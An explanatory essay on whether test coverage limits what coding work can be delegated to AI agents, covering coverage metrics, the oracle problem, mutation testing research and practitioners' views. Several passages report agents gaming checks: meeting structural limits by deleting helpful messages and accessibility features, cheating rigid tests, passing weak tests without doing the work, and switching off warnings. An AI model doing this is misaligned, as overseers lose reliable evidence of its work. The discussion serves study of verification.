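# Does existing test coverage limit what software work can safely be given to AI agents?

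## What a test suite checks and how an agent uses it

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. Programmers write most of these comparisons as small programs, called tests, so that a computer can repeat them after every change. The tests for a codebase (the source code files that make up a program) form its test suite.

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents made a growing share of code changes. An agent here is an AI model that edits code, runs commands and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. People often accept an agent's work because the existing tests, meaning those in the codebase before the agent began, still pass. People disagree about whether the amount and quality of those tests determine which work they can safely give to agents.

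### One function and its tests

A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that century years count only if they divide by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. In the programming language Python, the rule and one test of it look like this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    leap = (year % 4 == 0)
    if year % 100 == 0:
        leap = (year % 400 == 0)
    return leap

assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
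```

The percent sign gives the remainder of a division, so the first line inside the function sets `leap` to true when the year is divisible by 4. The next two lines handle century years. The last line of the code is an assertion, a test statement that compares an actual result with an expected one. If they differ, the test fails and the computer reports where.

This is a unit test, because it runs one small piece of code by itself. An integration test runs several pieces together. If the function were part of a hotel's booking website, an integration test might try to store a reservation for 29 February 2100, a date that will not exist, and assert that the database stays empty. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would, opening the page, typing the date, pressing the button and checking that an error message appears. Unit tests are quick, and a failure points to a small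 area of the code. End-to-end tests are slower, and a failure could come from almost anywhere, but they exercise the connections between parts, which unit tests leave out.

Coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests. Line coverage counts the lines that run. Testing the year 1900 runs all four lines inside the function, so a single assertion brings line coverage to 100%. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests reach. The `if` has two outcomes (the year is a century year or it isn't), and 1900 reaches only one, so branch coverage is 50%. A second assertion, that 2024 is a leap year, reaches the other and brings branch coverage to 100%.

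Suppose someone now tries to simplify the code by changing the line about 400 to `leap = False`. Both assertions still pass and both coverage figures stay at 100%, but the function gives the wrong answer for 2000. This is a regression, meaning that behaviour that worked before a change no longer does. It is also a false pass, meaning a wrong change that passes every test.

Large tests can make coverage figures overstate how well code is tested. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a software developer describes rebuilding an internal analytics dashboard with agents, which also wrote all its tests. One file had no unit tests but showed 100% statement coverage and 75% branch coverage, because a large acceptance test, which checks the application from the outside, called the file's functions while checking other behavior. The developer found the gap through mutation testing,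 which plants small faults in the code and counts how many make a test fail.

### The oracle problem

The assertion about 1900 is useful only because somebody knew the answer. Testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's output is right, which may be an assertion, a written specification or another program they trust. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output and the oracle. The first three are usually easy to set up. But the oracle is hard, because for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

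A test can therefore check only behaviour that someone has stated or recorded. (Crashes are a partial exception, since a crash is nearly always wrong whatever the program's purpose.) Stated and recorded behaviour can produce identical tests. The assertion about 1900 might come from the calendar rule, or from a tool that ran the function and saved its answer as the expected one. Programmers call the second kind a characterization test. It records what a program does now, whether or not that is right.

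If the function had contained `leap = False` from the start, such a tool would have recorded the wrong answer, that 2000 is not a leap year, as the expected one. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that assertions recorded this way catch later changes in behavior but cannot reveal faults already in the version that supplied them. Mughal and Bilal go further and class existing tests in general with the code itself as a source of authority, because the systems they reviewed treat those tests as a record of what the code currently does. They present this as a classification rule for their review and allow that some tests carry independent requirements. Still, anyone who inherits an old suite has the same difficulty, because a line that expects `False` does not show whether a person worked out the answer or a tool copied it.

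People can also disagree about what the right output is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines the oracle narrowly, as a judgment of whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the code, and notes that engineers may still disagree. For example, Microsoft Excel deliberately treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, to stay compatible with files from the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. A program that has to match Excel's internal day numbers must reproduce that error.

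### The agent's loop

In the example of the booking site with the faulty function and its recorded test, a customer born on 29 February 2000 complains that the site rejects their date of birth. Someone passes the complaint to an agent.

The agent reads the task, searches the codebase for code that handles dates and finds `is_leap_year`. Its first edit deletes the special treatment of century years, so 2000 now counts as a leap year. When it runs the suite, the test for 1900 and the recorded test for 2000 both fail because they expected false and got true. The agent reads the failures and sees that the one for 1900 exposes a real mistake in the edit, so it puts the century check back, this time with the exception for years divisible by 400, and runs the suite again. Only the test for 2000 still fails.

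*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes two reasons an existing test might fail after a change: either the change broke something by accident and the code needs fixing, or the change in behaviour is deliberate and the test is out of date. Here the test is out of date, so the agent corrects it, the suite passes, and the agent stops and writes a summary of what it did. If the complaint had been about something else, the same edit to the same kind of test could have removed the only sign of a regression. The article argues that agents will not always choose correctly, though a good suite makes them less likely to break behaviour people wanted to keep.

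In this example, the tests guided the agent as it worked, since the failure on 1900 led it to replace a bad fix with a better one. The passing suite at the end is the evidence a person would rely on to accept the work.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of how tests steer agents. In early 2026, 16 agents running Anthropic's model Claude spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran in an endless loop, picking up a new task whenever it finished one. Carlini thought the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checker was nearly perfect, so he put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback around them. The tests printed only a few lines, since long output crowds the limited text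 a model can work with at once. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

The number of separate tests also mattered. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux operating system, the next task, was effectively a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Progress resumed when Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the files. Any failure then had to come from the remaining files, which the new compiler had handled, and agents could look for faults in different files.

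The same tests were harder to interpret as evidence of how well the compiler worked. The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux, but it was not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. It failed to build some projects, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations off. Carlini warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily see passing tests and assume the work is finished, when it rarely is.

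An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass will mostly hand over changes that pass, including wrong ones. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct than it would be if someone had written the code without looking at the tests and then run them once.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a task to an agent here means accepting some of its work unread, and how much goes unread varies. The most cautious reviewers read every changed line, try the program and treat the test results as a second opinion. Others read selectively. The dashboard's developer found that a good place to begin a review was wherever the agent had switched off a warning or relaxed a limit, and suggests looking harder at any changed file that ten or more other files call. Some reviewers skip the code and read only the tests, or read neither and click through the application by hand. At the other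 extreme, a team merges the change (adds it to the shared codebase) based only on passing tests, perhaps with no person involved.

The less people review an agent's work, the more they rely on the test suite. The dashboard project's developer let the agent write the tests with little oversight beyond manual testing and monitoring coverage. This was partly an experiment, but the developer also thinks it unrealistic to expect people to review every generated test. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, calls the prospect of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified "a real concern".

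The question has become pressing because of how much code agents produce. Agents wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines in two weeks. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them once. Agents now also port whole programs from one language to another, including the JavaScript runtime Bun.

The tasks have also grown longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their length with a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It measures the amount of human work in a task, and the agent is usually much faster. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant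 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The horizon estimates are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human timings, if it were as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate was much more robust. A bigger doubt concerns the kind of task. Time horizons rest largely on tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tasks are tidier than real work. At an 80%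 success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail. METR can tell which attempts failed because it chose tasks whose answers it can check. In an ordinary codebase, the existing tests or a reader must catch the failures, and a reader may not have the time. *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, a post on the programming blog emptysqua.re, argues that the most important question before giving a language model a month's work is whether a test oracle exists. It adds that in real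 software work, correctness is often ambiguous and there is no referee.

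## The main views of what limits delegation

People who write about coding agents rarely argue against tests, but they disagree about what a team can safely delegate when the tests pass. Some software engineers think the tests already in a codebase determine how much work an agent can take on there. Others reply that passing tests prove too little to determine that, or that a team can build the missing checks before the work starts. Still others look first at how reliable the agent is and how much harm a mistake could do. Many of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

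### The existing tests set the limit

Carlini argues that the tests must be nearly perfect because an agent running unattended relies on them to judge its progress, so it can stop at any wrong answer that passes.

Carlini kept finding gaps in the tests during the compiler project. He gathered established compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, and designed new tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. He responded by setting up a continuous integration pipeline, which runs the tests automatically on each change, with stricter rules to keep out changes that broke existing code.

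If Carlini is right, one task can be much safer to delegate than another that is equally difficult. An agent might rewrite a date library overnight if it has thousands of good tests, while an equally simple billing script with no tests would need someone to read every line.

His argument applies to checkers of any kind, though. The compiler was a new program with no existing tests, and he assembled the checks as the agents worked. In May 2026 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed a rule for a team's own test suite, quoted in Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You*: "Tests are the ratchet. 90% coverage, every PR, no exceptions." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that others can check before it joins the shared codebase. A ratchet is a mechanism that moves in only one direction. Tests work similarly because each one fails if a later change accidentally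 alters the behaviour it checks. If every change has to keep coverage at 90%, the tested part of the program grows as fast as the program does, however quickly agents write it. A computer can enforce the rule without taking up any reviewer's time.

A 100,000-line program with 90% line coverage still has 10,000 lines that no test runs. Logic, a software company, therefore requires 100% coverage, as its *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code* explains. At 95%, its developers would still be deciding which code was important enough to test. Even at 99.99%, a developer who found an uncovered line could not tell whether it was new or had been there for years. If coverage starts at 100%, any uncovered line must come from the current change. Logic wants the requirement to make the agent double-check what every line does, but does not think it guarantees code without bugs. Full coverage guarantees only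 that every line ran. The leap-year function kept 100% line and branch coverage after a change that made it wrong about the year 2000.

Companies that sell agents have made similar arguments. Eno Reyes of Factory, one such company, says in AI Engineer's *Making Codebases Agent-Ready* that reliable agents need both a good model and an environment in which a computer can check the team's engineering standards. Reyes thinks this takes work on the organisation as well as on the agent. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes how a developer on SkyWalking, an open-source system for monitoring software, directed several agents through rewrites that would conventionally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months. The developer made the architectural decisions and relied on automated tests to catch mistakes.

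### Passing tests show too little

Jenn Cooper, Forestwalk's chief technology officer, wrote *Test Coverage Won't Save You* in June 2026 in reply to Tan. She mainly argues that tests check whether code still does what it did before, not whether it does it in a good way.

Cooper is mostly worried about the structure of a codebase, which can get worse while every test passes. Suppose three agents working on the booking site each write their own function for displaying a date. Each function works, has tests and looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that change. The next agent that has to display a date finds three examples and nothing to show which is standard, so it may copy one, combine two or write a fourth. Human programmers used to notice such duplication and complain about it, and eventually someone cleaned it up. Agents produce changes too quickly for that, and Cooper thinks they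 respond even more strongly than people do to the patterns they find. Willison (2026), in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, likewise observes that agents in a tidy codebase follow the existing patterns "almost to a tee".

A high coverage requirement can make the duplication harder to remove. All three date functions now have tests, some of which may depend on a function's internals, so anyone who wants to merge the functions must first work out which tests still matter. Pike (2026), in *Link*, writes that at worst, tests get in the way of making the whole codebase more coherent, which is the task agents do worst.

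Cooper's description of tests leaves out those that programmers write before the code exists, which specify what the code should do rather than preserve earlier behaviour. Willison, an independent developer and co-creator of the web framework Django, has agents write a failing test first in every session, and then the code that makes it pass. Such a test can show that new behaviour is right, but it wouldn't reveal that the codebase already had three functions for the same job.

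Forestwalk keeps its tests and adds "fitness functions", which are automatic checks on the structure of the code. Its product takes part in live meetings, and agents sometimes wrote code in which one call to an AI model set off further calls, which could freeze a meeting. A fitness function now blocks that pattern. Other fitness functions cap a measurement at its current value, such as the number of outside libraries or the size of the code a browser has to download. In one example, a change fails the check because it increases the download from 700 to 729 kibibytes, and the check allows an increase of only 5.

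At first the agents satisfied these limits in unwanted ways, such as deleting helpful messages and removing accessibility features. The company rewrote the failure messages to list what the agent must not sacrifice. It also uses AI models to look for competing patterns before a change goes in, and to search each night for tests that protect designs it has abandoned. Cooper says these checks miss things and can be noisy. She and Tan both want automatic checks on every change, so they disagree mainly about what the checks should measure.

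Ed Lyons is more concerned with who writes the tests. *The Perils of Letting Coding Agents Write All of Your Tests* describes a theory, adopted by many organisations, that an agent with enough tests will notice and repair its own mistakes. Lyons thinks this might work if people wrote the tests, but agents write them so quickly and readily that developers hand over that job as well. Someone asks for full coverage and gets a 15,000-line pull request that raises it to 95%. Everyone is impressed, but nobody reads it. (Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take 37.5 hours, about a working week.) The team then relies on tests it doesn't understand to protect code it only partly understands.

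Testing a complicated component on its own requires mocks, which stand in for the other parts of the system. Before agents, developers usually gave up when the mocks became too hard to set up, which also limited what went into the suite. Agents carry on and produce fragile tests. Lyons spent two days having an agent reorganise a suite of such tests. It kept editing one copy of a test while an old copy in another directory continued to fail, and he eventually repaired the tests by hand. He now discusses the testing plan with the agent before it writes anything, and has it describe each group of tests in plain English so that he can remove the useless ones.

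A test suite can also lose its value because people stop trusting it. In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a week in which its staff had agents write all the code for an airline application. The application ran, but the build was often red, meaning that some automatic check had failed. Laycock worries that people who see red all the time stop investigating it and miss the next real failure. If they can't trust the checks, a green build doesn't reassure them either. She thinks experienced developers are cautious because they know that building something is different from keeping it working for real customers.

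The security company StrongDM went furthest in replacing tests. Its rules forbid people to write or read code, which Willison called "wildly irresponsible" while urging people to study how it could possibly work. StrongDM found ordinary tests too rigid, since much of its software contains AI models whose output varies, and too easy for the coding agent to cheat. It now runs the software through many scenarios and estimates the share of runs that would satisfy a user. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, but someone or something still has to judge what would satisfy a user.

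### The missing checks can be built first

The previous two views mostly concern codebases as they are. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about working with agents, asks what a team can do to an old codebase before letting agents work in it. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), he uses "brownfield" for a system whose code no longer fully describes how it behaves. Part of the description is in people's memories, in ageing services elsewhere in the company, and in other teams' expectations.

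Osmani divides such a codebase into three zones. Green code is isolated, follows current conventions and has good tests, so agents can work on it freely. Yellow code is of mixed quality, and agents may change it only after someone has written characterization tests. Red code handles sensitive functions such as logins, billing, permissions or payroll, or is understood by only a few people. Work on red code goes ahead only if a person works alongside the agent at every step. A person also decides which zone code belongs in, because Osmani finds that an agent left to choose will start with the most dangerous file.

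A yellow area becomes green when it has characterization tests and the person responsible for the code has reviewed the agent's first changes. On the booking site, the date code would be yellow. A tool could record the code's answers for every year from 1900 to 2100, and those 201 tests would catch almost any accidental change to the leap-year rule. But the recorded answer for 2000 would be wrong, so someone who knows the calendar still has to review the code.

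For yellow and red code, Osmani recommends a separate pass in which the agent reads the code without editing it and writes a short memo on where the code starts running, who owns it, what calls it, which tests exist and what remains unclear. Each claim in the memo cites a file or record. People should also write down what the agent can't work out from the code, such as the reason for an odd design. The skills.addy.ie tutorial *Add a feature to a codebase you did not write* begins with the agent recording the codebase's conventions and what a newcomer would get wrong. It emphasizes context, verification and reversible changes, on the grounds that agents do the most damage in existing codebases.

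A team can also write tests for a feature before it exists. Willison wanted to add file uploads to Datasette, his tool for publishing data. Six web frameworks already supported uploads, so he asked Claude to write tests that all six passed, and then to write a Datasette version that passed the same tests. These tests form a conformance suite, which can check any implementation of the same interface. When six independent programs agree on the expected answers, those answers are fairly trustworthy, and nobody had to work them out by hand.

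When checks were missing, a team at OpenAI routinely had its agent write them rather than withholding the work. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team spent five months building a product in which the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests. The team estimated that this took a tenth of the time of writing by hand. When Codex struggled, the team took it as a sign that a tool, a guardrail or some documentation was missing, and had Codex write it. The same agent therefore wrote both the code and its tests, an arrangement Lyons distrusts.

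How much a team can build depends on whether it has a source of correct answers. If the program should keep behaving as it does now, its current output is good enough for most purposes. For a common feature, other implementations can supply the answers. For a feature nobody has built before, someone has to decide what the program should do, and that decision takes no less work just because agents write tests quickly. The red zone is a different kind of exception, since Osmani gives no number of tests that would turn billing code green. Osmani says an agent's freedom should depend on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily people could notice and undo it.

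### Reliability and the cost of an error matter more

Programmers call the extent of possible damage the blast radius, and it is central to Markus Eisele's *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* (November 2026). Using the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, as the example, Eisele argues that confirming that a change worked is only part of deciding whether to trust an agent. The decision also depends on how well the person knows the task, the blast radius, the options for recovery and who else relies on the system. A passing test gives no information about the last three. The only user of a home computer can wipe it and start again, but a hospital can't do that with its appointment system while patients are waiting.

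In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison admits that he relies on agents' track record and no longer reads every line they write, even for software that other people will use. If he asks for a routine piece of a web service that fetches data from a database, he knows from experience that the agent will get it right. He compares this to working in a large company where another team provides an image-resizing service. He would read the documentation, try the service and look at its code only if something went wrong.

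He is uneasy about the comparison because a human team has a reputation to protect and answers for its mistakes, and an agent doesn't. He also sees a risk of "normalization of deviance", getting used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each good result makes it easier to trust the agent at a time when it fails.

Willison also values tests less than he used to as a sign of quality. A project with a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to show that someone had taken care over it. He can now produce one in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking, even at his own projects, whether they were made with care. He would rather know that someone had used the program every day for two weeks. He still calls tests compulsory, since agents can write them with almost no effort, but he also has agents start the program and try it, because a test suite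 can pass when the web server won't start. He thinks the amount of checking needed depends on who a bug would hurt. In his view, nobody needs to read the code of a personal tool if its bugs hurt only its owner, but he calls the same approach grossly irresponsible in software for other people.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, agrees that reliability matters but doubts that agents are reliable enough. *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) argues that people underestimate the step from 90% to 99% reliability, which cuts errors tenfold, from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100. Gorman says anyone who has worked on high-integrity software knows that this step takes as much effort as reaching 90% did, and that reaching 99.9% takes as much again. The difference grows when tasks depend on one another. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time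 completes 20 tasks in a row without a mistake in about 12% of attempts, compared with about 82% for an agent that is right 99% of the time.

The number of wrong changes that get through depends on both the agent's reliability and the tests. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 changes, 10% of its first attempts are wrong, and the test suite misses 20% of the wrong ones. Then 100 changes are wrong and 20 of them get through. If the suite missed only 10%, 10 would get through. If instead the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, 2 would get through with the original suite. With no tests at all, 10 of this more reliable agent's wrong changes would get through, half as many as with the weaker agent and the original suite.

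| First attempts that are wrong | Wrong changes the tests miss | Faults that get through, per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 2 |
| 1% | 100% (no tests) | 10 |

Cost can reverse the ranking. Twenty misaligned buttons that cost $50 each to fix come to $1,000, while two faults in a payment system at $10,000 each come to $20,000. The calculation also leaves out retries. An agent that tries again after a failed test gets another chance to produce a wrong change that passes, so the true number of faults would be somewhat higher. A more capable agent might also be better at passing weak tests without doing the work, in which case the suite would miss a larger share of its errors.

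Carlini's experience gives this view some support. He gave earlier Claude models the same project, and most could barely produce a working compiler. One later model passed large test suites but still couldn't compile any big real program, and only the next one could compile Linux. Even that model kept breaking old features near the end, despite the stricter checks. Good tests revealed the failures, but the agent could not fix all of them.

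### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can investigate, ranging roughly from how good a test suite is to which work cannot be judged by tests at all.

1. **Does coverage show how many faults a suite would catch?** Tan's 90% rule assumes that more coverage brings more protection. If two suites with the same coverage catch very different numbers of faults, a team needs another measure.
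2. **How often does a wrong change pass the existing tests?** If this is rare, a passing suite could justify merging work unread. If it is common, even a respected suite leaves a lot for reviewers to find.
3. **Do agents satisfy tests without doing the work?** StrongDM and Carlini both designed their checks with this danger in mind. An agent that looks for gaps in a suite makes a pass less informative than an agent that makes honest mistakes.
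4. **Can agents write the tests that are missing?** Osmani's plan for old codebases is much cheaper if they can. Lyons expects large suites that repeat the code's mistakes and that nobody reads.
5. **Can the old program stand in for missing tests?** Carlini used an established compiler to locate faults in the new one, and a team porting a program can compare the old and new versions in a similar way. The method depends on how much of the old behaviour is worth keeping.
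6. **Does success in migrations and refactors follow the test suite?** These jobs should suit agents best, because the right behaviour already exists. Yet Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, and Andrew Kelley, who created the language Bun was first written in, disagree about what its port shows.
7. **Which work can tests not judge?** Cooper's example is the structure of a codebase. Security, speed and whether a feature is worth having may also need some other kind of check, or a person.

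## Does coverage show how many faults a suite would catch?

A test can run a line without checking what it does, so Garry Tan's 90% rule protects a codebase only if the tests that raise coverage would also fail when the code is wrong.

A simple fee calculation can show the gap between coverage and fault detection. A delivery company charges 5 for weights up to 20, plus 2 for every unit of weight over 20.

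```python
def fee(weight):
    if weight <= 20:
        return 5
    return 5 + 2 * (weight - 20)

assert fee(10) == 5
assert fee(30) == 25
```

The first test stops at the first `return`, and the second goes on to the last line. Together they run every line and both outcomes of the `if`, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. If someone deletes the assertions and keeps only the calls `fee(10)` and `fee(30)`, coverage is still 100%, but the tests can fail only if the function crashes. A weak assertion is almost as bad. tianpan.co's *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* describes a test that only asserts that a result is "not null", which would pass here whatever number the function returned.

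### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing measures what the assertions contribute. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. It creates the faults by fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as swapping a comparison sign, changing a number or deleting a statement. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and a programmer could make the same mistake without any test failing.

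Here are five mutants of the fee function:

| Version | Fee at 10 | Fee at 30 | Result with these two tests | Fee at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 25 | passes | 7 |
| 1. `<=` becomes `<` | 5 | 25 | equivalent | 7 |
| 2. 20 in the condition becomes 21 | 5 | 25 | survives | 5 |
| 3. `2 *` becomes `3 *` | 5 | 35 | killed | 8 |
| 4. The minus sign becomes plus | 5 | 105 | killed | 87 |
| 5. The first `return 5` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 25 | killed | 7 |

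The last three mutants return a wrong fee at 10 or 30, so the suite kills them. The second charges 5 at weight 21, where the right fee is 7, but no test tries that weight. The first mutant sends weight 20 to the other formula, which gives 5 + 2 × 0, the same 5 as before. It behaves exactly like the original at every weight, so no test could kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

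mutation score = killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 ÷ (5 − 1) = 75%

Deleting the assertions lowers the score to 0 of 4, while coverage stays at 100%. With the assertions kept, adding a test that expects 7 at weight 21 kills the second mutant and raises the score to 4 of 4. A test at exactly 20 would not help, because the original and the second mutant both charge 5 there. The test at 21 also kills the third and fourth mutants, so tests at 10 and 21 alone would score 4 of 4. The suite with tests at 10 and 30 has the same size and coverage but misses the second mutant.

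No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person has to inspect the survivors, which takes a lot of work in larger programs. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) avoided inspecting thousands of survivors by counting every mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent. That made 35% of the mutants equivalent in one program and 0.4% in another, and some of them probably revealed real gaps in the tests. By the same rule, the second fee mutant would count as equivalent and the original two tests would score 3 of 3. Language models can now do some of the sorting. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests in a benchmark for coding agents, has a model compare each survivor with the correct code and explain any difference in behaviour.

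Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, since the simplest method runs the whole suite once per mutant. For HSQLDB, a database program with 178,000 lines of Java, the tool that Inozemtseva and Holmes used made 50,302 mutants. If the suite took one minute, running it on all of them would take 838 hours, or about five weeks, on one machine. Tools save time by skipping tests that never reach the changed line and by stopping each run at the first failure, but few teams would run mutation testing after every edit.

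### What coverage predicts

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to study how well coverage indicates how many faults a suite would catch. They made 31,000 small suites by drawing tests at random from the full suites of five open-source Java programs, the largest of which had 724,000 lines. For each program, they made 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

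They used Kendall's tau to measure how well ranking suites by coverage matches ranking them by mutants killed. Tau is 1 if the suite with more coverage always kills more mutants, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A tau of 0.8 means that the suite with more coverage kills more mutants in 90% of pairs. When they ignored suite size, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs.

But bigger suites run more code and also kill more mutants, so size alone could produce much of that match. When the researchers compared only suites with the same number of tests, tau always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 but stayed high enough to be useful, at between 0.46 and 0.85 depending on suite size and coverage type.

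A second measure better distinguishes running a line from checking it. It is the share of mutants that a suite killed among those on lines the suite ran. For HSQLDB, tau between coverage and this measure was −0.35 before any adjustment for size. Suites with more coverage tended to kill a smaller share of these mutants because they contained tests that ran a lot of code and checked little of it. *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, by the code-analysis vendor Teamscale, reports a similar weakness in system tests, each of which can run hundreds or thousands of methods. The rate at which system tests would discover bugs varied greatly between applications, and the lowest was 28.5%. Unit tests did better, and Teamscale considers coverage a meaningful indicator for them.

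Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured statement coverage (roughly, line coverage), branch coverage, and a more demanding kind similar to one that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. All three ranked the suites in nearly the same order, so a team that moved from a line target to a branch target would learn little more about which faults its tests would catch. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected code but that a fixed coverage figure makes a poor target.

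The random suites in their study rarely reached the very high coverage levels where Tan's rule applies. Some earlier research had found that coverage starts to matter only at those levels. Of the five programs, only Joda Time had a full suite that ran more than 90% of statements. The researchers thought this gap hardly mattered, since most developers would find such levels very difficult to reach. That was reasonable in 2014, but an agent can now raise coverage to 95% in one pull request, as in Ed Lyons's example.

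Another 2014 study, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, seems to contradict theirs. It points out that programmers rarely choose between several suites for one program, and usually want to know how good their only suite is. The researchers compared about 250 Java projects, each with its own suite, and found that statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed well. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

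Both results can be true. Across many projects, coverage separates the barely tested from the well tested, and the differences are large. Only 58% of the 1,254 projects that Gopinath's team first considered had any tests. A company deciding which codebases to open to agents could reasonably rule out those with 15% coverage. But coverage is a much weaker guide to which of two suites will catch more faults when both run 90% of the same program.

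### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Both of those studies judged suites by how many mutants they killed, which is a useful measure only if suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. But only one of the programs it studied had real faults, and that program had 38 in under 6,000 lines.

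Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They removed unrelated edits from each fix, so that the faulty and corrected versions differed only by the bug. Developers usually add or strengthen a test when they fix a bug, which gave the researchers 480 pairs of test suites, one that exposes the bug and one that doesn't. If mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, the suite that exposes the bug should also kill more mutants.

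It did so in 75% of pairs, while coverage rose in only 46%. In more than half the pairs, the test that exposed a real bug ran no statement in the affected code that the other tests had missed, so a team looking for uncovered lines would have had no reason to write that test.

The mutation score was slightly more sensitive than coverage. In the pairs where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score still rose 59% of the time, but the extra test killed only two more mutants on average, which barely changes a percentage calculated over thousands. A list of the surviving mutants would be more useful to a developer than the score.

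73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning the test that exposed the bug also killed a mutant the other tests had missed. About 10% more would have needed stronger or additional mutation operators. No obvious operator would have produced a mutant coupled to the remaining 17%, mostly because the algorithm itself was wrong. For example, one program checked whether `u * v` was zero when it should have checked whether either number was zero, and no standard operator turns the correct check into the faulty one. The faulty check sometimes gave the wrong answer because the product of two tiny numbers can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

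Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just's team had not accounted for suite size. They took 231 of the same Java bugs, added 68 from C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites of each size for every bug. The correlation between mutation score and finding the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. Only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real bug, and the rest added noise to the score.

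In the same study, among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores found bugs more often than suites picked at random, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. However, the researchers found no significant improvement for 40% of the Java bugs. They concluded that killing mutants is a good way to improve a suite, even though the mutation score is a poor estimate of how many real faults the suite would catch.

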